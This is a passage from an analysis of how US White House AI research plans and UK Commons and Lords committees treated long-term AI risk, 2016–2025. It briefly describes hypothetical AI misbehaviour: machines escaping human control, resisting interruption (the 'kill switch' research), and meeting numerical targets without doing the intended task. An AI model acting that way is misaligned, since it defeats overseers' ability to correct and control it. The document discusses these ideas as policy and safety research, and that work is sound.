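These ideas came from people who worried about long-term risk. The task force's footnotes cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the research priorities that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and a survey of possible responses to catastrophic risk from general AI. But the task force did not adopt everything such people had asked for. The four aims omit Bostrom's proposal on interruptibility, for instance, although the plan lists users' ability to regain control among the features of systems that people trust.

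### Whether the plan contradicts the policy report

The policy report and the research plan are mostly consistent on long-term risk. In the policy report, the council set superintelligence aside but also recommended research on longer-term capabilities. The research plan gives examples of that research, including work on software that rewrites itself. The council accepted long-term risk as a reason for research but not yet for new rules.

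The plan did not fund any research, including research on what the policy report declined to regulate. Its passages on general AI and self-improvement fill about a page. The four aims count as advice on long-term risk because the task force gave the safety of self-modifying systems as the reason for them. They are more direct than anything in the policy report's 23 recommendations, but the task force did not assign them to any agency or set a budget or deadline.

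One disagreement remains over the council's argument that the same policies would be appropriate whether or not the fears were justified. Research into proving that a machine's values will survive repeated rewriting is worth funding mainly if self-improving AI is a real possibility, because a carmaker, for example, has little use for such a proof. The council's argument therefore doesn't cover at least one of the four aims.

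The task force also noted that deep learning and the World Wide Web had both taken more than 30 years to develop from foundations laid in the 1960s. If safety research was equally slow and general AI was two or three decades away, researchers needed to begin immediately, though the task force did not draw this conclusion itself. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI had made a similar point in comments to OSTP, which MIRI reproduced. He wrote that public money could help researchers work on aligning AI with its users' values before serious problems occurred.

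### The December report on jobs

The White House's December 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, sets general AI aside, repeating the 20-year forecast from the policy report's covering letter. The rest covers how narrower systems affect jobs and wages, and proposes education, retraining and support for workers who lose their jobs. These remedies depend on the forecast. Retraining helps a driver whose job disappears if there is other work that people do better than machines, but general AI could by definition do that work too. The report makes no recommendations about long-term risk and assigns no money or organisation to it.

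### The 2019 update

The Trump administration asked the public in September 2018 whether the research plan needed changing. It received nearly 50 replies, none of which called for removing any strategy. The updated plan of June 2019 therefore kept the original seven strategies, added an eighth on partnerships with companies and universities, and placed new material in shaded boxes above the old text.

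Officials kept the 93 words on self-improving systems unchanged, but this is weak evidence of commitment because they reprinted almost everything in the original strategies. The new material is more informative. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that solutions to problems of AI safety and security "remain elusive", and called for safe methods for the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI". These methods would have to keep pace with increasingly powerful systems. "Containment" is close to the confinement that the task force had proposed in 2016, and it now applied to AI generally.

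The update also lists what agencies had done about safety since 2016. The Department of Transportation had issued new guidance on automated vehicles, and fourteen companies had published voluntary safety self-assessments. IARPA had announced two research programmes, SAILS and TrojAI, and DARPA had announced a third, GARD, all meant to protect AI systems from attackers. The Department of Defense had promised to lead in "military ethics and AI safety".

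None of these projects was about self-improving systems. The list omits some federal grants, so an agency may have funded a small study of value learning. But officials had good reason to advertise work that followed from the plan, so they would probably have listed a substantial programme. The update does not link any programme or funding to the long-term safety passage.

The original plan had a clearer effect on administration. The task force had pointed out that no federal working group coordinated AI research, and suggested creating one. By 2019 the group existed, and its duties included reporting the government's total spending on AI research every year. The annual total made it easier to see whether spending was rising from $1.1 billion, but could not show how much went to long-term safety.

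### The 2023 update

The Biden administration published the next edition in May 2023. Arati Prabhakar, who had been head of DARPA in 2016, now directed OSTP and chaired the committee responsible for the plan. More than 60 people and organisations had sent comments, and most discussed the safety of AI or its ethical and social effects.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) replaced the long-term safety passage with a new paragraph. It refers to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or other means. This stated the danger much more plainly than the 2016 plan had. The paragraph adds two other long-term risks: that AI might become so entangled with daily life that it caused large social or environmental problems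 nobody could predict, and that a system might learn to meet its numerical targets without doing the intended task.

However, the new paragraph leaves out all four research aims. It ends by saying that the risks are hard to quantify and need more research, but doesn't suggest what research. Ryan Hagemann had told OSTP in 2016 that such uncertainty was a reason to avoid alarming language, but by 2023 officials saw it as a reason for research. Even so, a scientist looking for federal support would have found the 2016 passage more useful, because it described specific projects.

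Officials also changed what they meant by general-purpose AI, which in 2016 had meant general AI. The 2023 section on general-purpose AI is mainly about foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of unlabelled data and then adapted to many uses. It gives GPT-4 as an example and recommends research on the models' false statements, biases, privacy problems and vulnerability to attack. These were urgent problems, but the section does not explain how such models might lead to the existential risk described twelve pages later.

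All three editions leave regulation to other documents. The plan could therefore describe a danger of any size without having to address whether the government should restrict the technology that might cause it.

### Plans for a rewrite

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and issued an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The order also called for an AI action plan, and the next edition of the research plan was to be consistent with it. On 29 April, OSTP asked in the Federal Register (2025) how it could rewrite "the previous administration's" plan. The consultation closed a month later, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted the replies on its page *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*.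 The new plan was to cover the next three to five years and make the country the "unrivaled world leader in AI".

Faster research and safer research can both serve that aim, so it does not settle what should happen to the passage on existential risk. The passage stayed by default in 2019 because officials added to the old text, but a rewrite would include it only if somebody chose to keep it.

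## The House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI, 2016–2017

The White House documents contain only what officials chose to publish about long-term risk. The Commons inquiry left a fuller record because MPs questioned witnesses in public, and the transcripts show which answers the MPs followed up.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked about jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. Its questions did not mention general AI or the loss of human control, although people worried about either could write under the last heading. The committee received 67 written submissions, including ones from Microsoft, the arms maker BAE Systems and the Law Society. Another came from 61 primary school children aged nine and ten, whose top priority for robots was to help disabled people move and walk.

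Twelve witnesses gave evidence in person on 24 May and 28 June. Most were academics, research funders or people from industry. Only Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked for an organisation that studied long-term risk. He shared his session with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons it considers unacceptable.

### General AI at the hearings

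Nicola Blackwood, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, raised general AI in her first question on 24 May. According to the committee's published transcript, she told the witnesses that Elon Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", while others thought general AI was decades away. Nick Jennings of the Royal Society replied that narrow AI was already in everyday use and that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

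Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, returned to the subject by asking whether AI might get out of control, even in the medium term. He apologetically called this the "Terminator" question, after the film in which a weapons system becomes self-aware and turns against people. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre, answered that science fiction would distract the committee from jobs and growth. Jennings thought no such thing would trouble anyone in the room during their lifetime. When Stringer pointed out that the witnesses were not ruling it out, Philip Nelson, who chaired the umbrella body for the UK's public research funders, said that good regulation would head off those scenarios "right away".

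Nelson's answer was weaker than it sounded. A few minutes earlier, another Labour MP, Jim Dowd, had asked how anyone could check a system that keeps learning while people use it. Jennings explained that engineers can already prove certain things about software that does not change, such as that a lift will never move with its doors open and will always come eventually. He said nobody really knew how to do this in general for systems that adapt, and Nelson agreed that it was a fundamental scientific problem. Regulators cannot enforce a standard that engineers do not know how to test, but no MP connected this problem to Nelson's later answer.

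In the second session, Cotton-Barratt told Blackwood that in surveys the average AI expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He allowed that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but said they also knew the technology better than outsiders. His figures were hard to reconcile with what Jennings had said, because many people in the room could expect to be alive in 2050. Blackwood repeated the 10 percent figure and then put her next question to Moyes, who said he had no idea about the future of general AI because it was not his field.

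Cotton-Barratt advised the MPs against trying to settle the long-term questions yet. But rules tend to last, so he wanted legislators to consider whether each new rule for current systems would still work if the machines became much more powerful.

Blackwood asked him whether it was too early for research on verifying what such systems would do. He said it would be for most technologies, because research gets easier as a technology gets closer and people can study working versions. He made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme, and thought the main problem was that too few people were doing the work. This was a good argument for spending public money on long-term risk. It rests mainly on the possible size of the effects, so Jennings's doubts about the date weaken it but don't refute it.

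The Conservative MP Chris Green asked how anyone would design "value alignment" between a machine and people's moral codes. Cotton-Barratt said researchers were still building agendas by breaking the problem into smaller questions they might be able to answer. At the end of the session he added that alignment might turn out to be easy or hard, and that reasonable people held each view. He did not want the government to assume alignment would be easy, and suggested that it support academic research or perhaps do its own.

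Roughly a dozen of the 82 questions that day touched on general AI or machines escaping control, so the MPs were curious, but they mostly asked when general AI would arrive and whether the films were plausible. Nobody asked Cotton-Barratt how a machine might escape control, what the research he wanted would cost, or who should pay for it. The jokes probably made the subject easier to drop, and Blackwood ended the first session by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

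She tried again at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's hearing on 28 June. According to the transcript, Paul Mason of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, answered by citing chatbots and machine translation, and said he thought some things in science fiction films were probably still a long way off. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, called general AI "a very distant prospect". He said recent progress came less from fundamental advances than from people finding narrow, data-rich tasks to which they could apply existing methods.

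Jobs took up much more of the second hearing. Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte said that over 15 years technology had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs and created about 3.5 million, which paid £10,000 a year more on average. He had asked a graduate colleague to repeat work that took him a 12-hour day as a first-year analyst in 1985, and she finished it in 40 minutes. But he had also forecast, with Osborne and another Oxford researcher, Carl Benedikt Frey, that about 35 percent of existing UK jobs could be automated within 10 to 20 years. Jobs that paid £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable than those that paid £100,000 or more. The estimate covered only what machines would be able to do, not their cost or any public resistance.

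Osborne's forecast did not assume general AI. He thought a machine could replace a worker without doing everything the worker did, just as word processors had replaced typing pools without being able to make coffee or chat. The possible effect on their constituents' jobs therefore gave MPs a reason to take AI seriously, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

### The joint submission and the Warnock model

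The Future of Humanity Institute also sent written evidence jointly with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford group. They argued that the best use of British expertise would be a "Warnock-Style" commission on AI. The Oxford Martin School (2016), part of the University of Oxford, reported that across its evidence the institute had asked the government to take a broad and global view of AI. The institute also proposed regulatory bodies in industry and government, and a standing body in which AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, companies and ministries would work together.

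The name comes from the philosopher Mary Warnock. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Doctors and scientists could now create human embryos outside the body, and no specific law governed what they did with them. In 1982 the government asked Warnock to chair a committee on the subject. Its 1984 report recommended that Parliament permit research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation, make later research a crime, and create an authority to license clinics and laboratories. Parliament put the main proposals into law in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work in 1991.

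People worried about long-term risk had good reason to like this example. Warnock's committee started while the technology was new, and its work led to a regulator with legal powers. The 14-day rule also restricted research itself, whereas most safety law applies to what companies sell.

Jennings praised the same model on 24 May, although he thought general AI was extremely distant. His interest was in public trust, and he contrasted Warnock's work with the handling of genetically modified plants, where he thought nobody had involved the public early enough. Nesta, the innovation foundation that had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission that February, drew the same lessons from fertilisation and modified crops. Support for a Warnock-style commission therefore did not imply a fear of superintelligence.

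The comparison has limits. There is no measure of how close a machine is to general AI that is as simple as the 14-day rule. AI development is also harder to inspect than a clinic, because a company can train a system in one country and sell it in another. Warnock's committee was temporary, so a permanent commission on AI would have been closer to Nesta's other precedent, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which could return to a subject as the science changed.

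### Google DeepMind's evidence and the visit of 6 June

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee repeatedly cited Google DeepMind's written evidence, which mostly covered nearer-term issues than general AI. The company described AlphaGo and told the MPs to expect new kinds of work as well as the decline of some existing skills. It called training in digital skills one of the most important steps the country could take. It also mentioned its own ethics board and raised the possible role of AI in weapons that choose their targets.

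Three MPs, Blackwood, Victoria Borwick and Matt Warman, toured the company's offices in King's Cross, London, on 6 June and met two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. The presentation began with chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov by evaluating 200 million positions a second. Twelve years later Pocket Fritz, a chess program, won a tournament in Argentina and played at a higher standard than Deep Blue while searching fewer than 20,000 moves a second. The lesson was that better methods could reduce the searching needed by a factor of ten thousand, so the speed of computers alone was a poor guide to how fast AI would improve.

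The founders then showed a video of a program that had learned to play old Atari games better than people, and explained how AlphaGo had trained. They said that Lee Sedol had won every game since the match, and that he credited AlphaGo with making his play more creative. They also described an app that helped doctors detect acute kidney injury. The MPs recorded that the app did not use AI. Newspapers had been asking how much patient data the company could access.

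The MPs noted that developers must keep AI within defined constraints, for instance through "safe exploration", one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They also noted that the company was talking to other AI developers about ethical standards.

Hassabis and Suleyman had founded the company to build general AI, and had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter the year before. They were better placed than any of the twelve witnesses to explain how they meant to keep such a machine under control. The MPs' account of the visit does not mention general AI, but it lists only some of the topics, so the subject may have come up and been left out.

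### Long-term risk in the report

The committee's report has one paragraph on general AI. In it, the MPs said that machine translation did not involve understanding language as people do. Such understanding would require general AI, which did not yet exist, and experts disagreed about whether it was possible and when it might arrive. The paragraph ends with a quotation from the 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who thought that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever".

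The MPs did not explain why it would be a mistake. Their paragraph does not describe a machine escaping control, so a reader who had missed the public argument would not have learned what Hawking feared. The next paragraph is about robots. The MPs reached no conclusion about general AI and left out the survey dates that Cotton-Barratt had given them. The White House report spent almost three pages on the subject, and at least described the danger and gave an argument for setting it aside.

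Under the heading "Safety and Control" the MPs wrote mainly about verification, transparency and bias. Several witnesses said that existing methods of checking software were inadequate for systems that change as they learn. Osborne admitted that researchers had concentrated on small performance gains on well-defined tasks and treated understanding their algorithms as secondary. AlphaGo's strange but successful move was the example of a decision that nobody could explain. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted investigators to be able to inspect a system's logic after a disastrous decision, much as they investigate air accidents. Two researchers at the University of Nottingham warned that the choice of training data is likely to reflect people's unconscious prejudices.

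All of this research could also help with superintelligence, since people cannot control a machine if they cannot predict or check its decisions. Cotton-Barratt had made that connection at the hearing, saying that better tools for understanding machines would make people happier to deploy even very advanced ones. The MPs quoted his support for transparency but did not mention advanced systems.

The MPs came closest to discussing long-term risk in a paragraph on a "kill switch", their term for work by Google DeepMind and Oxford academics on machines that do not learn to resist interruption. Nick Bostrom had recommended the same research to the White House that summer. The MPs presented it as an example of progress in testing software and did not suggest that a more capable machine might resist interruption more strongly.

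The report lists four conclusions and four recommendations. The MPs asked the government to publish its overdue digital strategy, establish a commission on AI, give the commission a broad membership, and set up the robotics council it had promised in 2015. None of the recommendations mentions general AI, superintelligence or extinction. The MPs proposed no money for research on long-term risk, so the subject could only have been taken up by the commission.

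The change in the committee's membership over the summer may partly explain why the report is so brief on general AI. Blackwood left in July to become a minister. Only five MPs attended the meeting on 13 September at which the committee agreed the report. Stringer and Dowd were absent, but Green, who had asked about value alignment, was there. However, committee staff normally draft these reports, and their draft may have been just as brief on the subject.

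Tania Mathias, the interim chair, expressed a similar view to the report in the committee's press notice, which appears as WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). She said AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, and that current systems had narrow roles.

Cath, Wachter and colleagues, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, compared the committee's report with those from the White House and the European Parliament. They thought all three lacked an overall vision of what a "good AI society" would be. This criticism differs from the complaint that the report neglected superintelligence, but the two are related, because a committee with such a vision would have had to decide how far it wanted the technology to go.

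### A commission to advise on limits

The MPs thought it too soon for regulations covering the whole of AI, but wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once. Their main recommendation was therefore a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. The commission would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of recent and potential developments in AI, establish principles for developing and using it, and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit its progress. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists and engineers, along with people from industry, campaign groups and the general public. It would also run a wide programme of public discussion.

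The unusual phrase "limits to its progression" could mean that some kinds of AI should not be built at all, or not until people knew how to control them. Long-term risk is the most obvious reason to want such limits. A committee interested only in faulty products would more naturally have written about limits on AI's use. Blackwood had also asked on 24 May whether there were any areas in which researchers should not be developing AI. Nelson did not name one, and talked about standards, regulation and the safety of air travel.

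Other parts of the report favour a narrower reading. The MPs listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the issues that needed continuing attention. When they described the commission's remit in their summary, they mentioned principles, advice and public dialogue but not limits. They never explained the phrase.

They may have been thinking of weapons, the only area where a witness had asked for a firm limit. Moyes wanted a person always to specify the target of an attack. The laws of war require commanders to judge whether each attack is proportionate, and he argued that a weapon able to roam over a wide area for a long time would broaden the meaning of "an attack" so far that no commander could make that judgement properly. Cotton-Barratt thought that letting machines decide to kill might be "a natural bright line", and that people should think carefully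 before crossing it, even for an apparent short-term benefit. The British government had said in 2015 that it was not convinced new rules were needed. The MPs reported this dispute but made no recommendation on it, though their commission could have taken it up.

The remit allowed the commission to study long-term risk but did not require it to. "Potential developments" would have covered general AI, and the organisations behind the joint submission would have been natural candidates for membership. But a commission run by people who agreed with Jennings could also have spent ten years on medical data and driverless cars and stayed within the remit. The MPs did not give long-term risk as a reason for the proposal, so it is at best a borderline recommendation on the subject.

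The government was already setting up a Council of Data Ethics at the Turing Institute, and Warman asked Cotton-Barratt whether AI needed its own council. Cotton-Barratt replied that the ethics of data science was probably the right level for the moment, because the algorithms were much the same, and that the question might need revisiting in a few years if AI became more sophisticated. The MPs chose to have both bodies and asked them to coordinate closely.

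The MPs did not discuss a problem with their choice of host. The Turing Institute existed to advance data science, so a commission there might have had to recommend limits on its own colleagues' research. Warnock, by contrast, was neither a doctor nor an embryologist. The broad membership would have helped, but the MPs did not say who should appoint the members, who should pay for the commission, or whether ministers would have to respond to its advice.

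### The replies

The Turing Institute replied on 21 October 2016, nine days after the report came out. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, quoted the letter from the institute's chief executive, Alan Wilson, to the committee's new chair, Stephen Metcalfe. Wilson repeated the proposed remit, including the words about limits, and wrote that if the recommendation went ahead the institute would "very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission". Metcalfe said he was pleased that the institute was ready. Wilson's offer depended on a decision that neither he nor Metcalfe could make, so Tech Monitor was too generous in calling this a big step forward.

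The Prime Minister, Theresa May, mentioned the MPs' report on 30 November in a letter about a separate study of robotics and AI. She said the report made the case for more coordination through a government strategy and stressed skills in science and mathematics (10 Downing Street, 2016). Those were two of the MPs' concerns, but her description left out the commission.

Ministers had already given the committee some indication that they preferred to get advice from existing bodies. Their first written evidence listed organisations that were discussing the effects of AI, and the MPs noticed that the government was not among them. When the MPs asked about its role, the government said it would help to manage any risks and would keep working with the national academies, the Government Office for Science, the Turing Institute and others to inform its decisions on ethics and governance.

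The formal response, published on 16 January 2017, took a similar position on principles and regulation. The next day, the Royal Society (2017) published a reaction from Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who chaired its joint project with the British Academy on the governance of data. They welcomed what they saw as a sign that ministers would consult experts when choosing principles and rules for technologies such as AI. This role for experts closely matches the first task the MPs had set for the commission, which was to find principles for the development and application of AI, but includes no equivalent of the second, which was to advise on limits to AI's progression.

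The MPs did not get their commission at the Turing Institute. A promise to consult experts did not address their main complaint, taken from Nesta's chief executive, that nobody was responsible for working out what to do about AI. Leyser and Richardson's project, which the government had already welcomed, could supply principles, but it was a temporary review of data. It could deal well with privacy and bias, which arise from the information people feed into a machine, but was a less likely place to ask whether some machines should not be built.

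The academies' project had more influence on what the government did next. Ministers later announced a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the British Academy's *The importance of governance in today's data driven world* describes as partly a direct response to the project's recommendation.

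## The House of Lords committee on AI, 2017–2018

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017, compared with the MPs' 67 submissions and twelve witnesses. A data-science company also taught its members to program a neural network, the kind of model behind deep learning. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the committee. The other twelve members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the film producer David Puttnam, the science writer Matt Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. In a later Lords debate, Clement-Jones praised them for reaching "such a high degree of unanimity" in nine intensive months (Parallel Parliament, 2018).

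The committee began with five questions: how AI affects people's everyday lives, what opportunities it offers the UK, what risks it brings and how to avoid them, how to involve the public, and what ethical issues it raises. As in the Commons inquiry, witnesses who feared losing control of AI had to raise that concern under a more general heading.

### What had changed since the Commons report

In October 2016 the MPs had complained that nobody was responsible for working out what to do about AI, but by April 2018 several organisations were responsible for parts of that work. In April 2017 the Royal Society published a report on machine learning, in which it favoured separate rules for each sector of the economy over one set of rules for AI. In June the Society and the British Academy called for a new body to oversee how organisations manage and use data.

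The government had meanwhile commissioned its own review. Lord Henley, a business minister, told peers in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) that the review was part of the government's new industrial and digital strategies. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who then ran the company BenevolentAI, led the review. In October 2017 they made 18 recommendations for making the UK the best place in the world to develop an AI business. The following month, the government replied in an industrial strategy that announced three new bodies. An AI Council, led by industry, would promote AI across the economy. A Government Office for AI, with civil servants from two departments, would manage policy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would review how the country governed data and AI, and advise ministers.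 The Alan Turing Institute, where the MPs had wanted to put their commission, became the national centre for AI research.

Matt Hancock, the digital minister, explained to the committee why the ethical work would go elsewhere. The institute was to champion AI research and would accept sponsorship from companies, so ministers did not want it to do "the thinking on the ethics" as well. The MPs had not discussed this conflict of interest when they chose the institute as a host.

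The new centre was the nearest thing to the MPs' commission. It would develop an ethical framework and recommend policy changes, and Hancock compared it to the fertility regulator that grew out of Mary Warnock's work. But he also wanted it to advocate publicly for the benefits of the technology and to develop "data trusts", standard arrangements for sharing data safely. The remit he described did not include advising on limits to AI's progress, which would have been awkward for an organisation that also had to promote AI.

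The peers thought the government might be creating a regulator by accident, since it planned to give the centre a basis in law. They also worried about the number of bodies. One witness, Nicola Perrin of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, had asked them to provide clarity instead of suggesting "yet another new body". They took her advice and assigned most of their proposals to organisations that already existed or that ministers had announced. If they had wanted to make someone responsible for long-term risk, they could have chosen one of these organisations.

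### Superintelligence in the report

The committee addressed superintelligence in the summary of its report. It had discussed the prospect of machines that "far surpass our own cognitive abilities", but considered many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". It described the real opportunities and risks as "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The White House had left superintelligence out of its executive summary.

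The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said in the introduction to its report that it would use "AI" to mean narrow AI unless otherwise stated. It said that narrow systems had improved quickly and were likely to have the greatest effect on people's lives, whereas there had been "little to no progress" on general AI. Its only source for this was written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. The committee gave no date or probability for general AI, although the White House had made a 20-year forecast and Owen Cotton-Barratt had given the MPs figures from surveys of experts.

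A lack of progress is good evidence that general AI was not about to arrive in 2018, but weak evidence of how long it would take. In a later chapter, the peers warned that the pace of AI's growth was "unpredictable". They were thinking mainly of narrow AI, but if experts could not predict the growth of a technology that already existed, they had less reason to be confident in their predictions about general AI.

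The committee also commissioned Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, to study British government policy on AI since the 1960s. In 1973 James Lighthill, who was not an AI specialist, had written a report for the UK's Science Research Council that doubted whether general-purpose AI was achievable in the twentieth century, if at all. Many AI researchers resented it. The study, which the committee published as an appendix, called his assessments "arguably prescient" and said many people in the field still considered such a system infeasible. It also noted that machine translation and speech recognition, goals since the 1960s, were only then producing concrete results, roughly as Lighthill had expected. Because researchers did eventually reach those goals, his record is a better argument for patience about general AI than for ruling it out.

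None of the 74 entries in the committee's list of conclusions and recommendations mentions general AI, superintelligence or extinction. The committee did not ask for funding for research on long-term risk or for the subject to be added to any organisation's duties. By the three measures, it did less about long-term risk than the White House, which had proposed watching for milestones and funding research on self-improving systems. The peers wanted the government to report to Parliament every year on its AI policies, but did not ask it to report on progress towards general AI.

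The Lords committee set the subject aside because it considered the fears unrealistic, whereas the National Science and Technology Council had argued that the same policies were right whether or not the fears were justified. The committee's reason is simpler and easier to defend, but it depends completely on the state of the technology. It would no longer hold if general AI began to look likely, and the committee's report contained no plan for that.

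### The argument that it was a distraction

Many AI researchers told the committee that Hollywood films and sensational journalism had given the public an unduly negative view of AI. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, and John Naughton, who writes about technology, said this drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from more immediate problems. Journalists accepted part of the criticism. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks.

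Other witnesses blamed the researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists inflated the potential of AI to win prestigious grants. David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but thought researchers were ultimately responsible for making sure the right stories appeared.

Walsh and Naughton had a point about newspapers, which can print only so many stories about AI, but their objection is weaker against research or government planning. A few specialists can study a remote danger without taking anyone away from work on biased software, and a minister can pay for both. The committee did not make this distinction, and treated exaggerated publicity about superintelligence as a reason to think about something else. It could equally have treated the publicity as a reason to commission a sober assessment.

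The peers knew about the more serious warnings. *AI*, an article for the Society for Computers and Law, sets the report against the background of Stephen Hawking's warnings and Elon Musk's statement that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The committee also heard from the British institutes that studied long-term risk, but the evidence it reported from them was mostly about people misusing AI. It cited written evidence from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on "spear phishing", in which criminals send a fraudulent email tailored to its victim. Writing such emails takes a lot of work, but AI could automate it for a huge number of victims.

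Six members of the committee visited Cambridge on 16 November 2017. At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades, they met three researchers from its sister organisation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the committee's note of the visit, the researchers discussed hackers, the need for scientists to consider how others might abuse their work, and the danger of an arms race in AI. They wanted countries to collaborate but were not optimistic about international restrictions. They also suggested that about 1 percent of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse should remain unpublished.

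Two other talks that day dealt more with general AI. Sarah Dillon, who worked on stories about AI, said the real issue was machines that were incompetent, or whose values were not sufficiently aligned with society's, rather than malevolent ones. Nate Soares of MIRI had made a similar distinction in his comments to the White House, and it answers the complaint about Hollywood.

Marta Halina, Henry Shevlin and José Hernández-Orallo, who studied the kinds of intelligence found in nature, told the peers that there were no good ways to measure intelligence in its various forms and no benchmarks for judging the progress of projects such as AlphaGo. This weakens the committee's statement that there had been little to no progress on general AI. Wooldridge's judgement may have been right, but without a measure it was an expert's impression that no one could check.

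### The visit to DeepMind

Eight members of the committee had visited DeepMind on 13 September, fifteen months after the MPs. They too met Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The peers' account of their visit, unlike the MPs', mentions general AI. It lists among the company's objectives the development of "the world's first general purpose learning machine", one that could adapt to any task.

The founders discussed AlphaGo and demonstrated a program that had taught itself the arcade game *Breakout* over hundreds of games, until it could win faster than a person. The peers recorded that AI was in its infancy and that nobody could fully comprehend what future systems might do. The company was concerned that the government might hinder research by regulating too early. Participants also considered a "kite mark", a label showing that an AI product met an agreed standard, as a possible first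 step towards industry-led rules.

The peers knew that one of the world's leading AI companies, based two miles from Parliament, was trying to build general AI. They could reasonably have doubted that it would succeed, but their chapters on risk and regulation do not discuss what the government should do if the company succeeded. A kite mark for finished products would not have covered a dangerous system still in the laboratory.

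### What the committee put first

The peers were most concerned about who controlled data. Machine learning systems improve with more data, and better systems attract more customers, who supply more data. Competitors could therefore find it impossible to catch up with a few large American and Chinese companies. The committee asked the government and the competition regulator to review such monopolies. It also wanted a national framework for sharing health records by the end of 2018. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients to test a kidney app, and the Information Commissioner had ruled that the trust broke data protection law.

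The committee cited a Royal Society survey in which 76 percent of people had heard of computers that can recognise speech and answer questions, but only 9 percent had heard the term "machine learning". It asked industry to find a voluntary way to tell customers when AI was making important decisions about them. It considered all forecasts of AI's effect on jobs speculative and recommended that companies match the government's spending on a national retraining scheme.

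Witnesses disagreed about who should pay when AI harms someone. Chris Reed, a law professor, was confident that the courts would always be able to decide whether somebody was liable. But he admitted that lawyers might need information from designers in another country, which would make cases "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". Karen Yeung of King's College London objected that by the time a court found a solution, somebody would already have suffered. The committee asked the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law in England and Wales, to decide whether existing law was adequate.

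In its strictest conclusion, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could produce a full explanation of its decisions. For some purposes, this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks until researchers found a way for them to produce such explanations. Like the White House's demand for "justified confidence" in a system's safety, this rule covered only the use of a system, not its development. The committee adopted it because people need to trust the systems that make decisions about them, so it is at most a borderline case of a policy on long-term risk.

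The peers decided that regulating AI as a whole would be inappropriate "at this stage". Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey had pointed out that companies could avoid an AI law by no longer calling their products AI. Others argued that a bank's software or a medical device already had a regulator who understood the field. Relying on existing regulators is sensible for narrow AI, but general AI could work in every sector, so none of them would have been clearly responsible for it.

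### Autonomous weapons

The committee dealt most directly with human control when it considered autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, described several levels of autonomy. The British Brimstone missile can change course but pursues a target a person chose. The American Patriot system decides to fire on its own, but a person has a short time to veto the decision. A fully autonomous weapon would find and attack its own targets.

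The Ministry of Defence said it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. But it defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which Sharkey thought was so demanding that the promise was effectively meaningless. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Britain could therefore build a weapon that its allies would call autonomous and still say it had kept its promise.

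The committee warned of "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory" and asked the government to bring its definition into line with other countries' within eight months. The committee took no position on an international ban, which 22 countries supported and the British government opposed.

This dispute is relevant to general AI, which also lacks an agreed test. A government that promises not to build a technology, or to act when it arrives, can keep the promise by choosing a definition that is hard to meet. The peers recognised this problem with weapons but did not apply it to their own statements about general AI.

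### The AI code

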